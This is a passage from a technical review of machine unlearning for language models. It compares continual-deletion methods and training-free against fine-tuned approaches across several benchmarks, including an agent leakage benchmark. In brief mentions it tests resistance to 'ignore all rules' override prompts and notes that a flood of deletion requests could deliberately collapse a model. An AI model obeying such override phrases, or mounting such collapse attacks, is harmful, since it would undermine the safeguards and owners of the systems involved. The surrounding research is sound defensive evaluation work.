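This is 0.27 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.007 when $p$ is 0.5. The second change is a mask on the updates, so that each round starts by training all the weights and ends by training only 30% of them, with priority given to those that earlier requests did not use. Finally, weights that earlier requests changed get a lower learning rate.

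The mask is also meant to protect utility, but the published formula appears to have a sign reversed. It favours weights whose changes during the copy's training would lower the retain loss. ALKN then moves those weights the opposite way, which would raise that loss. The code may not contain the same error.

After the five requests on Phi-1.5, ALKN kept 87% of the original utility, compared with 35% for NPO with a retain term. Part of this advantage comes from forgetting less. On the fifth group, the full method kept utility at 0.45 but failed the forget-quality test with 0.011. Without its adjustment for half-forgotten tokens, ALKN easily passed the test with 0.57, but utility fell to 0.34.

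FIT, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) present in *FIT to Forget*, reduces the amount of unlearning instead. It splits each request into short chunks, compares them with everything the model has already unlearned, and keeps any that are new. A chunk that closely resembles an old one goes through a second check, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are nearly the same sentence but contain different personal data. FIT measures the model's loss on the request with and without the chunk, and skips the chunk only if the loss barely changes.

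Next, FIT chooses an unlearning method for the request. It measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the text's embeddings, which gives an estimate of how much the model relies on that text and takes little compute. FIT applies aggressive methods, such as training on random labels, to requests with low scores, NPO to those with middling scores, and NPO with a KL retain term to those with high scores. It then switches off each layer in turn to see how much it matters to the request, and updates only the most relevant layers.

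Xu and colleagues tested FIT with up to 300 requests, while earlier studies typically used fewer than ten. On Llama-3-8B, FIT beat ALKN and O3 by up to 0.09 on their measure of forgetting and 0.08 on their measure of retention. They built both measures and the benchmark themselves. They also warn that someone could deliberately send many deletion requests to make the model collapse, a security risk that the other papers don't emphasise.

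### Protecting earlier deletions with projections

Wu and colleagues designed metamorphosis representation projection (MRP) to make forgetting irreversible. For each request, they collect the model's activations on 200 examples to forget and 200 to retain. They subtract from the forget activations everything that lies along the retained directions, then find the two strongest directions in what remains. A matrix inserted after selected layers removes these directions from every activation. If the rows of $Q$ are the directions, the matrix is

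$$P = I - Q^{\mathsf T}Q.$$

This works like Nullify's projector, but it removes forget directions instead of retained ones, and no further projection can restore them. Fine-tuning then adjusts $Q$ to increase the loss on the forget set and reduce it on the retain set. For the next request, the method adds new directions to the old ones and repeats the process.

MRP had the best score in their comparison after unlearning four subjects, and it trained only about 100,000 parameters. It also resisted relearning. After five passes through related biology questions, accuracy on the unlearned topic was 0.383, close to the 0.35 expected from guessing, while other methods reached about 0.5. But the guarantee is weaker than "irreversible" suggests, because fine-tuning can shift the old directions along with the new ones, and anyone who has the model could leave out the projections and use the original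 weights, which remain intact.

Belieni and colleagues use projections to restrict the training updates. Their method, continual orthogonal projection (COP), relies on the fact that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W x = 0$ for every input from earlier forget sets, the layer responds to those inputs exactly as before. After each request, COP stores the main directions of the inputs that the forget set produced at each layer. If the columns of $V$ are the stored directions and $G$ is a later gradient, COP replaces $G$ with

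$$\tilde G = G(I - VV^{\mathsf T}).$$

Suppose all the earlier inputs lie along $(1,0)$ and the new gradient for one output is $(3,4)$. COP removes the component along $(1,0)$, leaving $(0,4)$. A step of size 0.1 then lowers the output for an input of $(0,1)$ by 0.4 and leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged. COP also removes this component from the retain gradient, so training to repair utility can't restore deleted material along the protected directions.

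Belieni and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, later deletion requests never change the model's output on earlier forget examples. Their experiments don't fully meet those conditions, because they store at most 256 directions per layer for each request to save space, and their optimiser adjusts the step after the projection. Paraphrases of the deleted text may also fall outside the protected directions.

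The protected directions also accumulate. Many layers in the smaller of the two models tested have 2,048 inputs, so eight requests at 256 directions each could protect every available direction and leave those layers impossible to update. The experiments stopped at five requests. Storing fewer directions per request delays this limit but protects earlier deletions less well.

### Results that disagree

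Belieni and colleagues added COP to four fine-tuning methods and compared them with O3 and ALKN. One test used TOFU. The other used RWKU, a benchmark of questions about famous real people, whom the model knows from pretraining. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B after five requests. In the forgetting columns, which give extraction strength for TOFU and overlap with the true answers for RWKU, lower is better:

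| Method | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, utility | RWKU, forget set | RWKU, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| NPO with COP | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| SimNPO | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
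| Refusal training | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Refusal training with COP | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| O3 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ALKN | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

COP kept gradient ascent and refusal training from collapsing on TOFU, though forgetting was usually slightly weaker. For NPO on RWKU, it improved forgetting and left utility about the same. Several RWKU utility scores are higher than the original model's because the retain term trains on some of the questions used to compute the score. All the results come from a single random seed.

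The results for ALKN are hard to reconcile with those in its own paper. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report a utility loss of 2% after the first request and 13% after the fifth, but Belieni and colleagues saw utility fall by about a third after the first request and almost disappear by the third. Belieni and colleagues used different models and smaller requests, and measured utility slightly differently. ALKN's settings may transfer badly to other models, a problem that also affects ordinary unlearning. This is a more likely explanation than carelessness, because Belieni and colleagues tuned every method for the best balance of forgetting and utility.

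O3 fails in opposite ways on different tests. On TOFU it preserved almost all utility but forgot little, while on RWKU it forgot well but lost most of the utility. Wu and colleagues ranked it second to MRP, but found that it reduced accuracy by about 20% on retained subjects and to below chance on forgotten ones. A detector that fires too rarely would explain the TOFU result, and one that fires too often might explain the others. None of the papers tests this directly on RWKU.

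These studies don't establish a ranking of the five repairs. The new method does best in each paper, but COP's comparison omits MRP and FIT, and MRP's omits ALKN, FIT and COP.

### Starting again from the original model

A developer could avoid interference between rounds by keeping the original model. When a new request arrives, the developer would combine it with all earlier requests and unlearn them together from the original. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, this change raised NPO's score from 0.172 to 0.943, more than MRP achieved when it handled the subjects one at a time, and helped RMU almost as much.

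Starting again after each request means reprocessing all the earlier ones. If 20 requests of equal size arrive one by one, the developer processes $1+2+\dots+20=210$ batches this way, compared with 20 in the sequential approach. Pooling the requests into groups of five cuts the 210 to $5+10+15+20=50$. A 30-day legal deadline, as in the example from Lee and colleagues, leaves some time for pooling.

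Larger forget sets are also harder to unlearn. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that, with Llama-3.2-1B, utility after gradient ascent was 0.59 when the forget set was 1% of TOFU and zero when it was 5%. With NPO, the same increase lowered utility from 0.59 to 0.45. Starting again removes the damage from interference, but the total amount to forget still grows.

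The developer also has to keep every forget set and a model that has unlearned none of them, so this approach is a poor fit for privacy requests.

### Turning requests into rules

A training-free system can handle new requests without changing the model. ICCU (in-context continual unlearning) turns each request into a set of short written rules. Pan and Wang use a sentence encoder to group the forget examples by topic. For each group, they show some examples to a language model and ask it to describe what the requests have in common. One resulting rule covers detailed instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological agents. ICCU stores each rule with the centre of its group, and the developer can then discard the examples.

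When a query arrives, ICCU measures its distance from the nearest centre. If the query is too far away, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, ICCU retrieves the three nearest rules and asks a language model whether the query matches any of them. If the verdict is "yes", the query is refused. Another version asks for the verdict and a draft answer in one step, and discards the draft if the verdict is "yes".

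The collection of rules after $T$ requests is the union

$$\mathcal R = R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_T,$$

which is the same whatever order the requests arrive in. A developer can also cancel a deletion by removing its rules. Fine-tuning offers neither property, because each update depends on the ones before it.

These are the shares of questions that ICCU refused with Llama-3-8B after processing all the requests, next to a filter that simply asks the same model whether the question is off limits:

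| Questions | ICCU | Prompted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 96.8% | 39.5% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 97.1% | 63.7% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 93.4% | 32.8% |
| MMLU (should be answered) | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| Deleted TOFU authors (10%) | 92.5% | 50.7% |
| Retained TOFU authors (90%) | 0.6% | 14.8% |

The high refusal rates are partly due to the test setup, because Pan and Wang formed the groups from the same benchmark questions they tested on and set the distance limit to include 95% of each request's questions. Paraphrased questions about the deleted authors are a better test, and ICCU refused 94.0% of those. It also refused at least 94% when the questions were wrapped in instructions to ignore all rules. Translating the questions into Chinese caused a bigger problem, as ICCU wrongly refused 28% of those about retained authors.

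A longer test used 20 deletion requests, each covering five of 100 TOFU authors. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by no more than 0.02 as later ones arrived, and the lowest rate for any request was 93%, so ICCU kept forgotten material from returning. The refusal rate for questions about the 100 retained authors rose from 2% after the first request to about 5% by the end.

Some of that increase may come from the distance limit. Each request has its own limit, and ICCU applies the largest one to every query, so a single request on a very broad topic would widen the gate around all the others. The check against the written rules reduces this effect, because a query that passes the gate still has to match a rule before ICCU refuses it. Without that check, ICCU refused 5.0% of MMLU questions instead of 3.1%.

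Pan and Wang also used fine-tuning to make Qwen3-14B unlearn the three hazardous subjects one after another. Gradient ascent and NPO both reduced its MMLU accuracy from 74.7% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. O3 reduced it to 61.9%, and the single-step version of ICCU reduced it only to 73.3%. After ICCU, the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions was between 26% and 29%, but these figures mean little because the test program replaced each refusal with a random choice from the four options.

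### Ten rounds with GUARD-IT

GUARD-IT, which steers the activations of queries that pass its gate, was also tested on repeated requests, one for each of the ten authors in TOFU's 5% split. The score after each request was a harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, measured on the full 5% split and on retained material. GUARD-IT scored 0.62 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.61 with the 3B model, and neither score changed between the sixth request and the tenth.

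They also tested eight fine-tuning methods on each of the two model sizes. By the tenth round, the scores of eight of the 16 combinations had fallen to zero, including gradient ascent and gradient difference at both sizes. A few held up, including RMU with a KL retain term, which still scored 0.48 on the smaller model and 0.46 on the larger one and produced fluent text.

The comparison favours GUARD-IT because GUARD-IT restarts from the original model in every round. It regroups all the forget documents received so far and computes new steering vectors, whereas each fine-tuned method continues from its own previous result. Fine-tuning can also do much better when it starts from the original model and unlearns everything at once. On the 3B model, NPO fell to zero over the ten rounds but scored 0.51 when it unlearned the whole 5% split at once. RMU with a KL term did better over ten rounds,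 scoring 0.46 compared with 0.08 at once.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that the clustering step found the same groups in the first six requests as in all ten, because the authors named in the requests share topics. Since the test always covered all ten authors, GUARD-IT's constant score implies that it was already suppressing answers about the last four before their requests arrived. A reference model retrained at that stage would still have been able to answer questions about those four. The test shows that GUARD-IT doesn't deteriorate over ten rounds, but it gives little evidence of whether the system can separate a new request from similar material that nobody has asked to delete.

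### What the growing store costs

ICCU needs little storage. The 400 rules from the 20-request test, with the centres of their groups, would fit in a few megabytes. The prompt doesn't grow with the store, because ICCU retrieves at most three rules per query. Most ordinary questions stop at the first gate. ICCU took an average of 45 milliseconds per question to decide on MMLU, compared with 146 milliseconds on hazardous biology, where nearly every question also needed the check against the rules. The larger concern is that, as the store grows, more harmless questions will fall close to some rule.

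Several of the fine-tuning repairs also have to keep a store:

| Approach | What the developer keeps for later requests |
|---|---|
| O3 | Trained adapters and a detector |
| ALKN | A record of which weights earlier requests changed |
| FIT | Past forget data, or at least its embeddings |
| MRP | Two more directions per request in each selected layer |
| COP | Up to 256 more directions per request in each layer |
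| Starting again | The original model and every forget set |
| ICCU | Written rules and the centres of their groups |
| GUARD-IT | Every forget document, or its embedding and activations |

COP's store of directions to protect can become large. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, 256 directions take up an eighth as much space as the matrix itself, so after eight requests that each add 256 directions, the store would be as big as the matrix.

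Starting again is the only approach that clearly requires keeping the full text of every request. FIT could compare new requests with stored embeddings, and GUARD-IT could regroup stored embeddings and average stored activations. But both would still keep a separate record for each deleted document.

ICCU's rules contain less, and Pan and Wang state that nobody can recover the original examples from the rules or the centres, but they don't report trying. In the 20-request test, each rule summarised about five questions on average, so some rules probably describe a particular author quite closely. Anyone who gained access to the store could then read, in plain English, which subjects people had asked the model to forget.

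## Training-free and fine-tuned unlearning compared on the same tests

Few studies compare training-free and fine-tuned unlearning on the same tests. In those that do, the choice of measure matters a great deal, because a method can change what the model writes without making the true answer much less probable.

### Guardrails as a baseline

In 2024, Thaker and colleagues asked whether simple prompts and filters, which they called guardrails, could match fine-tuning. They assumed that users reach the model only through a company's interface and don't try to trick it. They argued that it is too late to revoke the data if people already have the old weights.

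For Harry Potter, they compared their instruction with a Llama-2-7B model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books. Twenty steps of fine-tuning reduced the model's familiarity with the books more than the instruction did. A prompted Llama-2-13B did better than the 7B model after those 20 steps, and prompted GPT-4 did better than every Llama model, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of the method from that of model size. Fine-tuning also did less damage to accuracy on HellaSwag, which was still 56% after 120 steps but fell to 19% with the instruction.

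WMDP needed a different filter. Its questions are multiple choice, and nobody can tell from a single letter whether an answer is dangerous, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. Llama-2-7B judged whether each question concerned a subject such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it was too specialised for that, the main model received an instruction to give a random wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, which should be low in the first three columns and high in the others:

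| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous chemistry | Virology (MMLU) | Computer security (MMLU) | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 46.1 |
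| Filter on the question | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 56.6 |

SSD (selective synaptic dampening) weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set. The filter forgot about as much as SSD and preserved far more performance outside that set. It forgot less than RMU, leaving the biology score 16 points higher, but RMU also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects and reduced virology to the level of guessing. The filter's 10-point lead on chemistry is weak evidence in its favour, since RMU's score there is the same as the original model's.

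Thaker and colleagues thought these results reflected the benchmarks as much as the methods. They expected that real deletion requests would rarely be as easy to sort by name as TOFU's questions, so they recommended benchmarks with more complicated links between the data to forget and the data to keep.

They also found that TOFU's truth ratio can become undefined when a filter is in place. Most of the paraphrased true answers contain the author's name, so a filter that blocks the name gives those answers a probability of zero, and the ratio then divides by zero.

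They mainly objected that the benchmarks examined only a model's outputs. Such tests can't show what fine-tuning adds beyond a filter, even if it does remove something from the weights. They considered it unproven that fine-tuning was more robust than filtering, and asked for measures that could distinguish the two. Relearning tests such as Deeb and Roger's are one such measure, though they have mostly shown how much information fine-tuning fails to remove.

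### GUARD-IT against 16 other methods

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* has the broadest comparison on TOFU. It tests GUARD-IT, which steers activations when a gate recognises the query, against 12 methods that require training and four that don't. The main tests use Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, five random seeds, and TOFU's 1% and 5% splits.

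Their forgetting score is the harmonic mean of four terms:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{1-E}+\dfrac{1}{1-X}+\dfrac{1}{1-P}+\dfrac{1}{1-T}}.$$

$E$ is extraction strength, and $X$ is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the preceding ones. $P$ is the probability of the paraphrased true answer, and $T$ compares that probability with those of the false answers. The designers then took the harmonic mean of this score and utility, and used a separate classifier to label the answers as fluent or gibberish.

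These are some of the results for the 8B model on the 5% split:

| Method | Forgetting and utility combined | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gradient difference | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| SimNPO with a KL retain term | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| WGA | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| RMU | 0.24 | 0.87 |

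Gradient difference has the best combined score but produces gibberish about the deleted authors. Of the methods that stayed fluent, UNDIAL clearly did best here, and its combined score equals the reference's. It also beat GUARD-IT on the 3B model, by 0.64 to 0.61. SimNPO's lead on the 8B model is less convincing because its text was much worse.

GUARD-IT scored highest on the 1B model at 5% (0.62) and on the 1B and 3B models at 1% (0.64 and 0.66). On the 8B model at 1%, CEU scored 0.62 against GUARD-IT's 0.58, but CEU's answers were somewhat less fluent.

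GUARD-IT's designers mainly claim that it performs consistently. In all six combinations of model and split, it kept utility within 0.01 of the original, scored at least 0.53 for forgetting and kept fluency at about 0.80 or more. No trained method met all three limits in every combination. UNDIAL, for example, scored only 0.08 for forgetting on the 3B model with the 1% split. But the limits of 0.53 and 0.80 are GUARD-IT's own worst scores, so another method could fail this test while scoring better on average.

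Tuning may also have favoured GUARD-IT. Its designers chose its layer and steering strength from a sweep, but trained nearly all the gradient-based methods with a single learning rate for 5 or 10 passes. UNDIAL's forgetting score at 1% was 0.48 on the 1B model, 0.08 on the 3B and 0.49 on the 8B. This variation looks more like the result of a bad setting than a limit of the method.

On two other model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, UNDIAL was usually the best trained method. GUARD-IT beat it by 0.03 to 0.16 on both sizes of Gemma 4. On Qwen 3.5, GUARD-IT narrowly beat another trained method, SatImp, at 0.8 billion parameters, but UNDIAL beat GUARD-IT on both splits at 2 billion.

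#### How close it comes to the retrained model

A higher forgetting score isn't always better. On the 1B model at 1%, GUARD-IT overshot the retrained reference, with 0.68 against 0.62.

TOFU's forget quality avoids this problem because it compares the two models directly. GUARD-IT easily passed on the 1% forget split, scoring 0.77 on the 1B model and 0.92 on the 3B, but failed on the 5% split, scoring 0.0014 and 0.0043. NPO passed on the 5% split with 0.14 on the 1B model, although its utility fell from 0.60 to 0.45.

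GUARD-IT's failure at 5% is mostly an effect of sample size. By Maini and colleagues' formula, its score of 0.77 on the 40 questions at 1% corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.15 between the two models, and its score of 0.0014 on the 200 questions at 5% corresponds to a gap of about 0.19. A gap of 0.15 would also have failed at 5%, with a score of about 0.02. GUARD-IT was therefore only slightly further from the reference at 5%, and its pass at 1% is weaker evidence than it looks.

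#### A refusal behind the same gate

The test that put a refusal instruction behind GUARD-IT's gate also shows how much the steering contributes to the forgetting score. On the 1B model at 1%, utility was the same with either method, but the forgetting score was 0.68 with steering and 0.13 with the instruction. Forget quality was 0.77 with steering and 0.003 with the instruction, a failing result.

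Their explanation is that a refusal withholds the answer but leaves its likelihood in place. All four terms of the forgetting score depend on the probabilities the model gives to answers that the tester supplies, whatever the model would have written itself. The harmonic mean then gives the most weight to the worst term. Suppose an instruction lowers three of the measures to 0.5, but the model can still complete 95% of the answer from its opening words. The score is

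$$\frac{4}{2+2+2+20} \approx 0.15.$$

The explanation is right about the score, but the experiment does not test refusal cleanly because the model mostly ignored the instruction. A system that replaced every flagged answer with a fixed refusal would reveal nothing on those queries yet still score 0.07, the same as the original model.

Which result matters depends on what outsiders can see. If they can read only the text, a reliable refusal protects privacy better than steering that lets half the answer through. But anyone who can read the model's probabilities could still find the answer it refused to give.

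The four competing training-free methods mostly scored badly on the same measure. In-context unlearning and a method that edits an external knowledge base scored between 0.00 and 0.09 for forgetting, no better than the original models. ECO, which adds noise to the prompt, scored between 0.08 and 0.26. CAST, another steering method that intervenes only on some inputs, reached 0.58 in two cases but scored 0.08 on the 8B model at 1%.

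### Hazardous knowledge and news articles

GUARD-IT also did well on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Zephyr-7B. It cut accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. With RMU, accuracy was 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.5% on MMLU. The difference between the two methods is small, and the result covers only one of WMDP's three subjects. GUARD-IT could also have lost much more accuracy on a single MMLU subject than on average, as RMU did in Thaker and colleagues' table, where it lost 20 points on computer security but only one overall.

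Both GUARD-IT and Nullify, which steers without a separate gate, have results on MUSE's news articles. The first two columns show how well the model answers questions, and the best score in each column is the one closest to the reference:

| Model | Deleted articles | Retained articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 33 | 54–55 | 0 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.7 | 55 | −1 |
| Nullify | 27 | 51 | −5 |
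| SimNPO | 45 | 40 | 73 |
| NPO | 57 | 38 | 109 |
| Gradient difference | 31 | 28 | 108 |
| LUNAR | 55 | 52 | −100 |

The two steering methods do far better on privacy leakage and keep nearly all the retained knowledge. Nullify is the closest overall to a retrained model. GUARD-IT suppresses almost every answer about the deleted articles, including the third that a retrained model could still get right from other sources. This goes beyond deletion, though a publisher might welcome it. GUARD-IT's score on word-for-word recall is much closer to the retrained model's, at 19.9 compared with 20.8.

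On the Harry Potter version, GUARD-IT had a utility of 69.6, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. The gradient-based methods all reduced both measures of memory to zero, but none had a utility above 52.7.

### Nullify on TOFU

Zhai and colleagues tested Nullify on TOFU with Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
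| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| LUNAR | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

All four methods pass the forget-quality test on both splits, so the differences in that score matter little. On the 10% split, Nullify's lead over SimNPO reflects a largest gap of about 0.055 rather than 0.061, a difference of roughly two questions in 400.

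Nullify's main advantage is in retention, and the utility score, which is an average, partly hides it. Nullify and SimNPO both have a utility of 0.62 at 10%, but the overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the true answers was 0.95 with Nullify and 0.54 with SimNPO. SimNPO made up the difference in the average with higher scores on questions about real authors and general facts.

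Nullify also takes little time and memory to set up. Preparing and evaluating one configuration took 5.2 minutes and 14 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, compared with 13 to 58 minutes and 79 gigabytes for the methods that update all the weights. LUNAR, which trains only a small component, took 6.3 minutes and 16 gigabytes.

### Testing an agent instead of a model

A model can reveal a secret outside its final answer. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put unlearned models inside an agent that can search documents and look up records. They invented 5,000 people, each with a birth date, address, occupation and employer, and tried to make the agent forget 1,000 of them.

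They checked six channels: the agent's written reasoning, the terms it sends to its tools, those terms together with what the tools send back, the documents it retrieves, its final answer, and a summary it writes on request. They counted a query as a leak if the secret appeared in any channel. In each experiment, they put the secrets in only one place: the weights, the prompt, a collection of documents or a database.

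Leak rates are much higher when the extra channels are counted. When Llama-3.1-8B held the secrets in its weights, its final answer revealed them on 15% of queries, but the answer and the summary together revealed them on 68%. When the secrets were in the database, StaR, a filter that cleans the agent's reasoning, cut leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46%. The total across all channels stayed at 86% because the database's reply still contained the record. An ordinary user might never see that reply, so this leak matters most when other people can read the agent's logs.

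K-Bench's score multiplies three factors:

$$K = (1-\text{leakage})\,(1-|\text{change in retained answers}|)\,(1-\text{added failures}).$$

Leakage is the average share of the secret that the worst channel reveals. Added failures are the tasks that the agent can no longer complete properly. With leakage of 0.1, a change of 0.2 in retained answers and 0.3 added failures, the score is $0.9\times0.8\times0.7$, or about 0.50. An agent that leaks nothing because it has stopped working therefore scores badly.

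Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods, nearly all of which change weights, on secrets held in the weights. These are some of the scores:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Retrained reference | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| FLAT | 0.76 | Collapse | Collapse |
| RMU | Collapse | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| LoKU | Collapse | Collapse | 0.74 |
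| WGA | Collapse | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ELM | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| SimNPO | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| ECO (outside the 20) | Collapse | 0.91 | 0.92 |

FLAT trains the model to refuse, LoKU trains low-rank adapters, and ELM erases a concept with a low-rank change. "Collapse" means that the agent failed at least half of its tasks. The agent collapsed in 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, and in 16 of those it failed every task. The label is not very informative for Llama, whose agent already failed 50.5% of tasks before unlearning. ECO raised that failure rate by only 2.5 points.

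No method led on more than one model, so a ranking from a single model is a poor guide to the next.

#### Why the trained methods failed

Some agents leaked less because they could no longer do their tasks. After refusal training, Llama leaked only 7% of the secret information on average, but it failed on 98% of tasks. In a separate multiple-choice test, it still picked the true value 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a reference model that had never seen the secrets. NPO damaged Llama less, but the model still picked the true value 95% of the time. On Mistral, NPO lowered this to 40%, much closer to the reference model's 14%, but the agent then failed on 55% of tasks.

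FLAT on Llama is the most interesting exception, because it revealed no complete secret in any channel, even when Yu and colleagues reworded the questions. When they asked it to complete sentences, it filled in plausible but wrong values, whereas the original model leaked 70% of the time on this test. A model without the knowledge would do the same, but so could a model that retains the knowledge and suppresses the answer, so they don't count this as removal.

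K-Bench tests whether the agent reveals something and does not include a relearning test, so it can show that knowledge remains but can hardly show that it is gone. The conclusion that none of the 20 methods "demonstrably removes" a secret therefore does not by itself mean that all 20 left the secret in place.

On Qwen, ten of the 20 methods kept at least 80% of the retained answers without making the agent much less reliable. LoKU reduced leakage from 0.77 to about 0.25 and kept 99% of the retained answers. A retrained model leaks only 0.07, mostly through accidental overlaps in format.

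The comparison disadvantages fine-tuning in some ways. Yu and colleagues gave most methods the same training budget instead of tuning each one, and ten of their versions differ noticeably from the published ones. They also trained the models on plain questions and answers, which may have made the models lose their ability to act as agents. Training on examples of agents at work might prevent this, but Yu and colleagues regard that as a different method. The results also may not apply to facts learned in pretraining, because the secrets were put into the weights by fine-tuning.

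#### What the successful methods had in common

ECO was the only method that achieved selective forgetting without depending on a special adapter. On Mistral and Qwen it scored about as well as the retrained reference. But Yu and colleagues replaced its trained classifier with the true list of people to forget, so its gate made no errors.

O3 had the same advantage, scoring 0.997 on Llama with a perfect detector that switched off the adapter holding the secrets. The share of queries that leaked rose from zero to about 4% when the detector was 95% accurate, 8% at 90%, and 35% when it guessed at random. Real detectors make errors, so both scores are upper limits.

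Yu and colleagues tested three methods that edit activations at one layer and leave the weights unchanged. When the secrets were in Llama's weights, none of the three prevented leakage while keeping the agent usable. One barely reduced leakage, from 0.77 to 0.75. The other two brought it close to zero, but the agent then failed every task, including those about people it should have remembered.

Even with a perfect gate, ECO can make an agent fail more often when the secrets are in a database. The noise garbles the person's name, so the agent looks up the wrong thing. Llama's failure rate rose from 9% to 73%. In most of its answers to these queries and to queries on the document collection, the agent named a different person and gave that person's real address, occupation or employer.

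K-Bench counts such an answer as successful forgetting because it doesn't reveal information about the person in the question. Sometimes, though, it reveals information about another person who had also asked to be forgotten. Counting those cases as leaks roughly doubles ECO's leakage, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

### Why two studies disagree about ECO

GUARD-IT's designers found that ECO left memorization nearly intact, while Yu and colleagues found that it was the best method they tested. Both groups cite the same paper by Liu and colleagues, but they ran slightly different systems. In K-Bench, ECO had a perfect gate and used a fixed pattern to choose which words to corrupt, whereas the original uses a trained classifier.

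ECO seems to have worked poorly in the GUARD-IT comparison. With the 1B model, its utility fell from 0.60 before unlearning to 0.50 at 1% and 0.42 at 5%. Liu and colleagues saw no such loss on TOFU. A less accurate gate would explain both the lost utility and part of the shortfall in forgetting.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. K-Bench searches the text an agent writes, while the forgetting score in the GUARD-IT comparison uses the probability of a known answer. Suppose noise in the prompt results in probabilities of 0.3 for the true answer and 0.6 for a wrong one. K-Bench's agent always chooses the most likely answer, so it would never reveal the secret. But the true answer is still quite likely, and someone who could sample ten answers would have a 97% chance of seeing it.

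ECO has a further disadvantage on TOFU because it corrupts only the question, and the true answer that the tester supplies often contains the author's name. Once "Carmen Montenegro" appears in the answer, the model has the clue that the noise was meant to hide and can predict the remaining words from memory. Extraction strength would then stay high even if the model could not have produced the name itself. Neither study tests this explanation, but it fits how both measures work.

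The measures can disagree in the other direction too. With GUARD-IT, the 1B model's likelihood-based score indicated more forgetting than the retrained reference's, yet its answers still shared half their wording with the true ones. A search for the secret might well find it in some of them. Yu and colleagues did not test GUARD-IT or Nullify, so neither has a K-Bench result.

### Who ran the tests, and on which models

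Of these four comparisons, only K-Bench comes from researchers who were not proposing or advocating an unlearning method. GUARD-IT's designers ran its TOFU comparison themselves. Zhai and colleagues ran Nullify and LUNAR but copied the other scores from Fan and colleagues, who invented SimNPO. Thaker and colleagues took RMU's scores from Li and colleagues, who developed RMU.

Bugs in shared software can also distort comparisons. Yu and colleagues found that the OpenUnlearning toolkit computes UNDIAL's loss incorrectly, because it includes positions in the text that training should ignore, and they corrected this for their own tests. The GUARD-IT paper used the toolkit's version of every gradient-based method, so UNDIAL may have beaten GUARD-IT despite the bug, which may also explain UNDIAL's erratic results.

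None of these studies compares training-free and fine-tuned unlearning on a model with more than 9 billion parameters. GUARD-IT tests models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, Nullify 7 and 8 billion, and K-Bench 7 to 9 billion. Yu and colleagues also tested eight commercially served models, all of which leaked secrets from the prompt and from outside sources, but the researchers could not apply any unlearning method to these models without deeper access. Thaker and colleagues had no fine-tuned GPT-4 to compare with their prompted one.

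Larger models could change the ranking in either direction. Prompts worked better on larger models in Thaker and colleagues' tests, but GUARD-IT's forgetting score fell as the Llama models grew, from 0.68 to 0.66 to 0.54 on the 1% split, even though its designers steered the largest model more strongly.

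## Methods that combine prompts or gates with training

A prompt can make a model withhold one subject and leave the rest almost untouched, but it stops working as soon as someone removes it. Fine-tuning lasts longer but is harder to limit to one subject. Several research groups have tried to combine these advantages by training either the main model or an extra component that must run beside it to do the job of the prompt or gate. The results depend largely on which of the two they train.

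### Training a prompt into the weights

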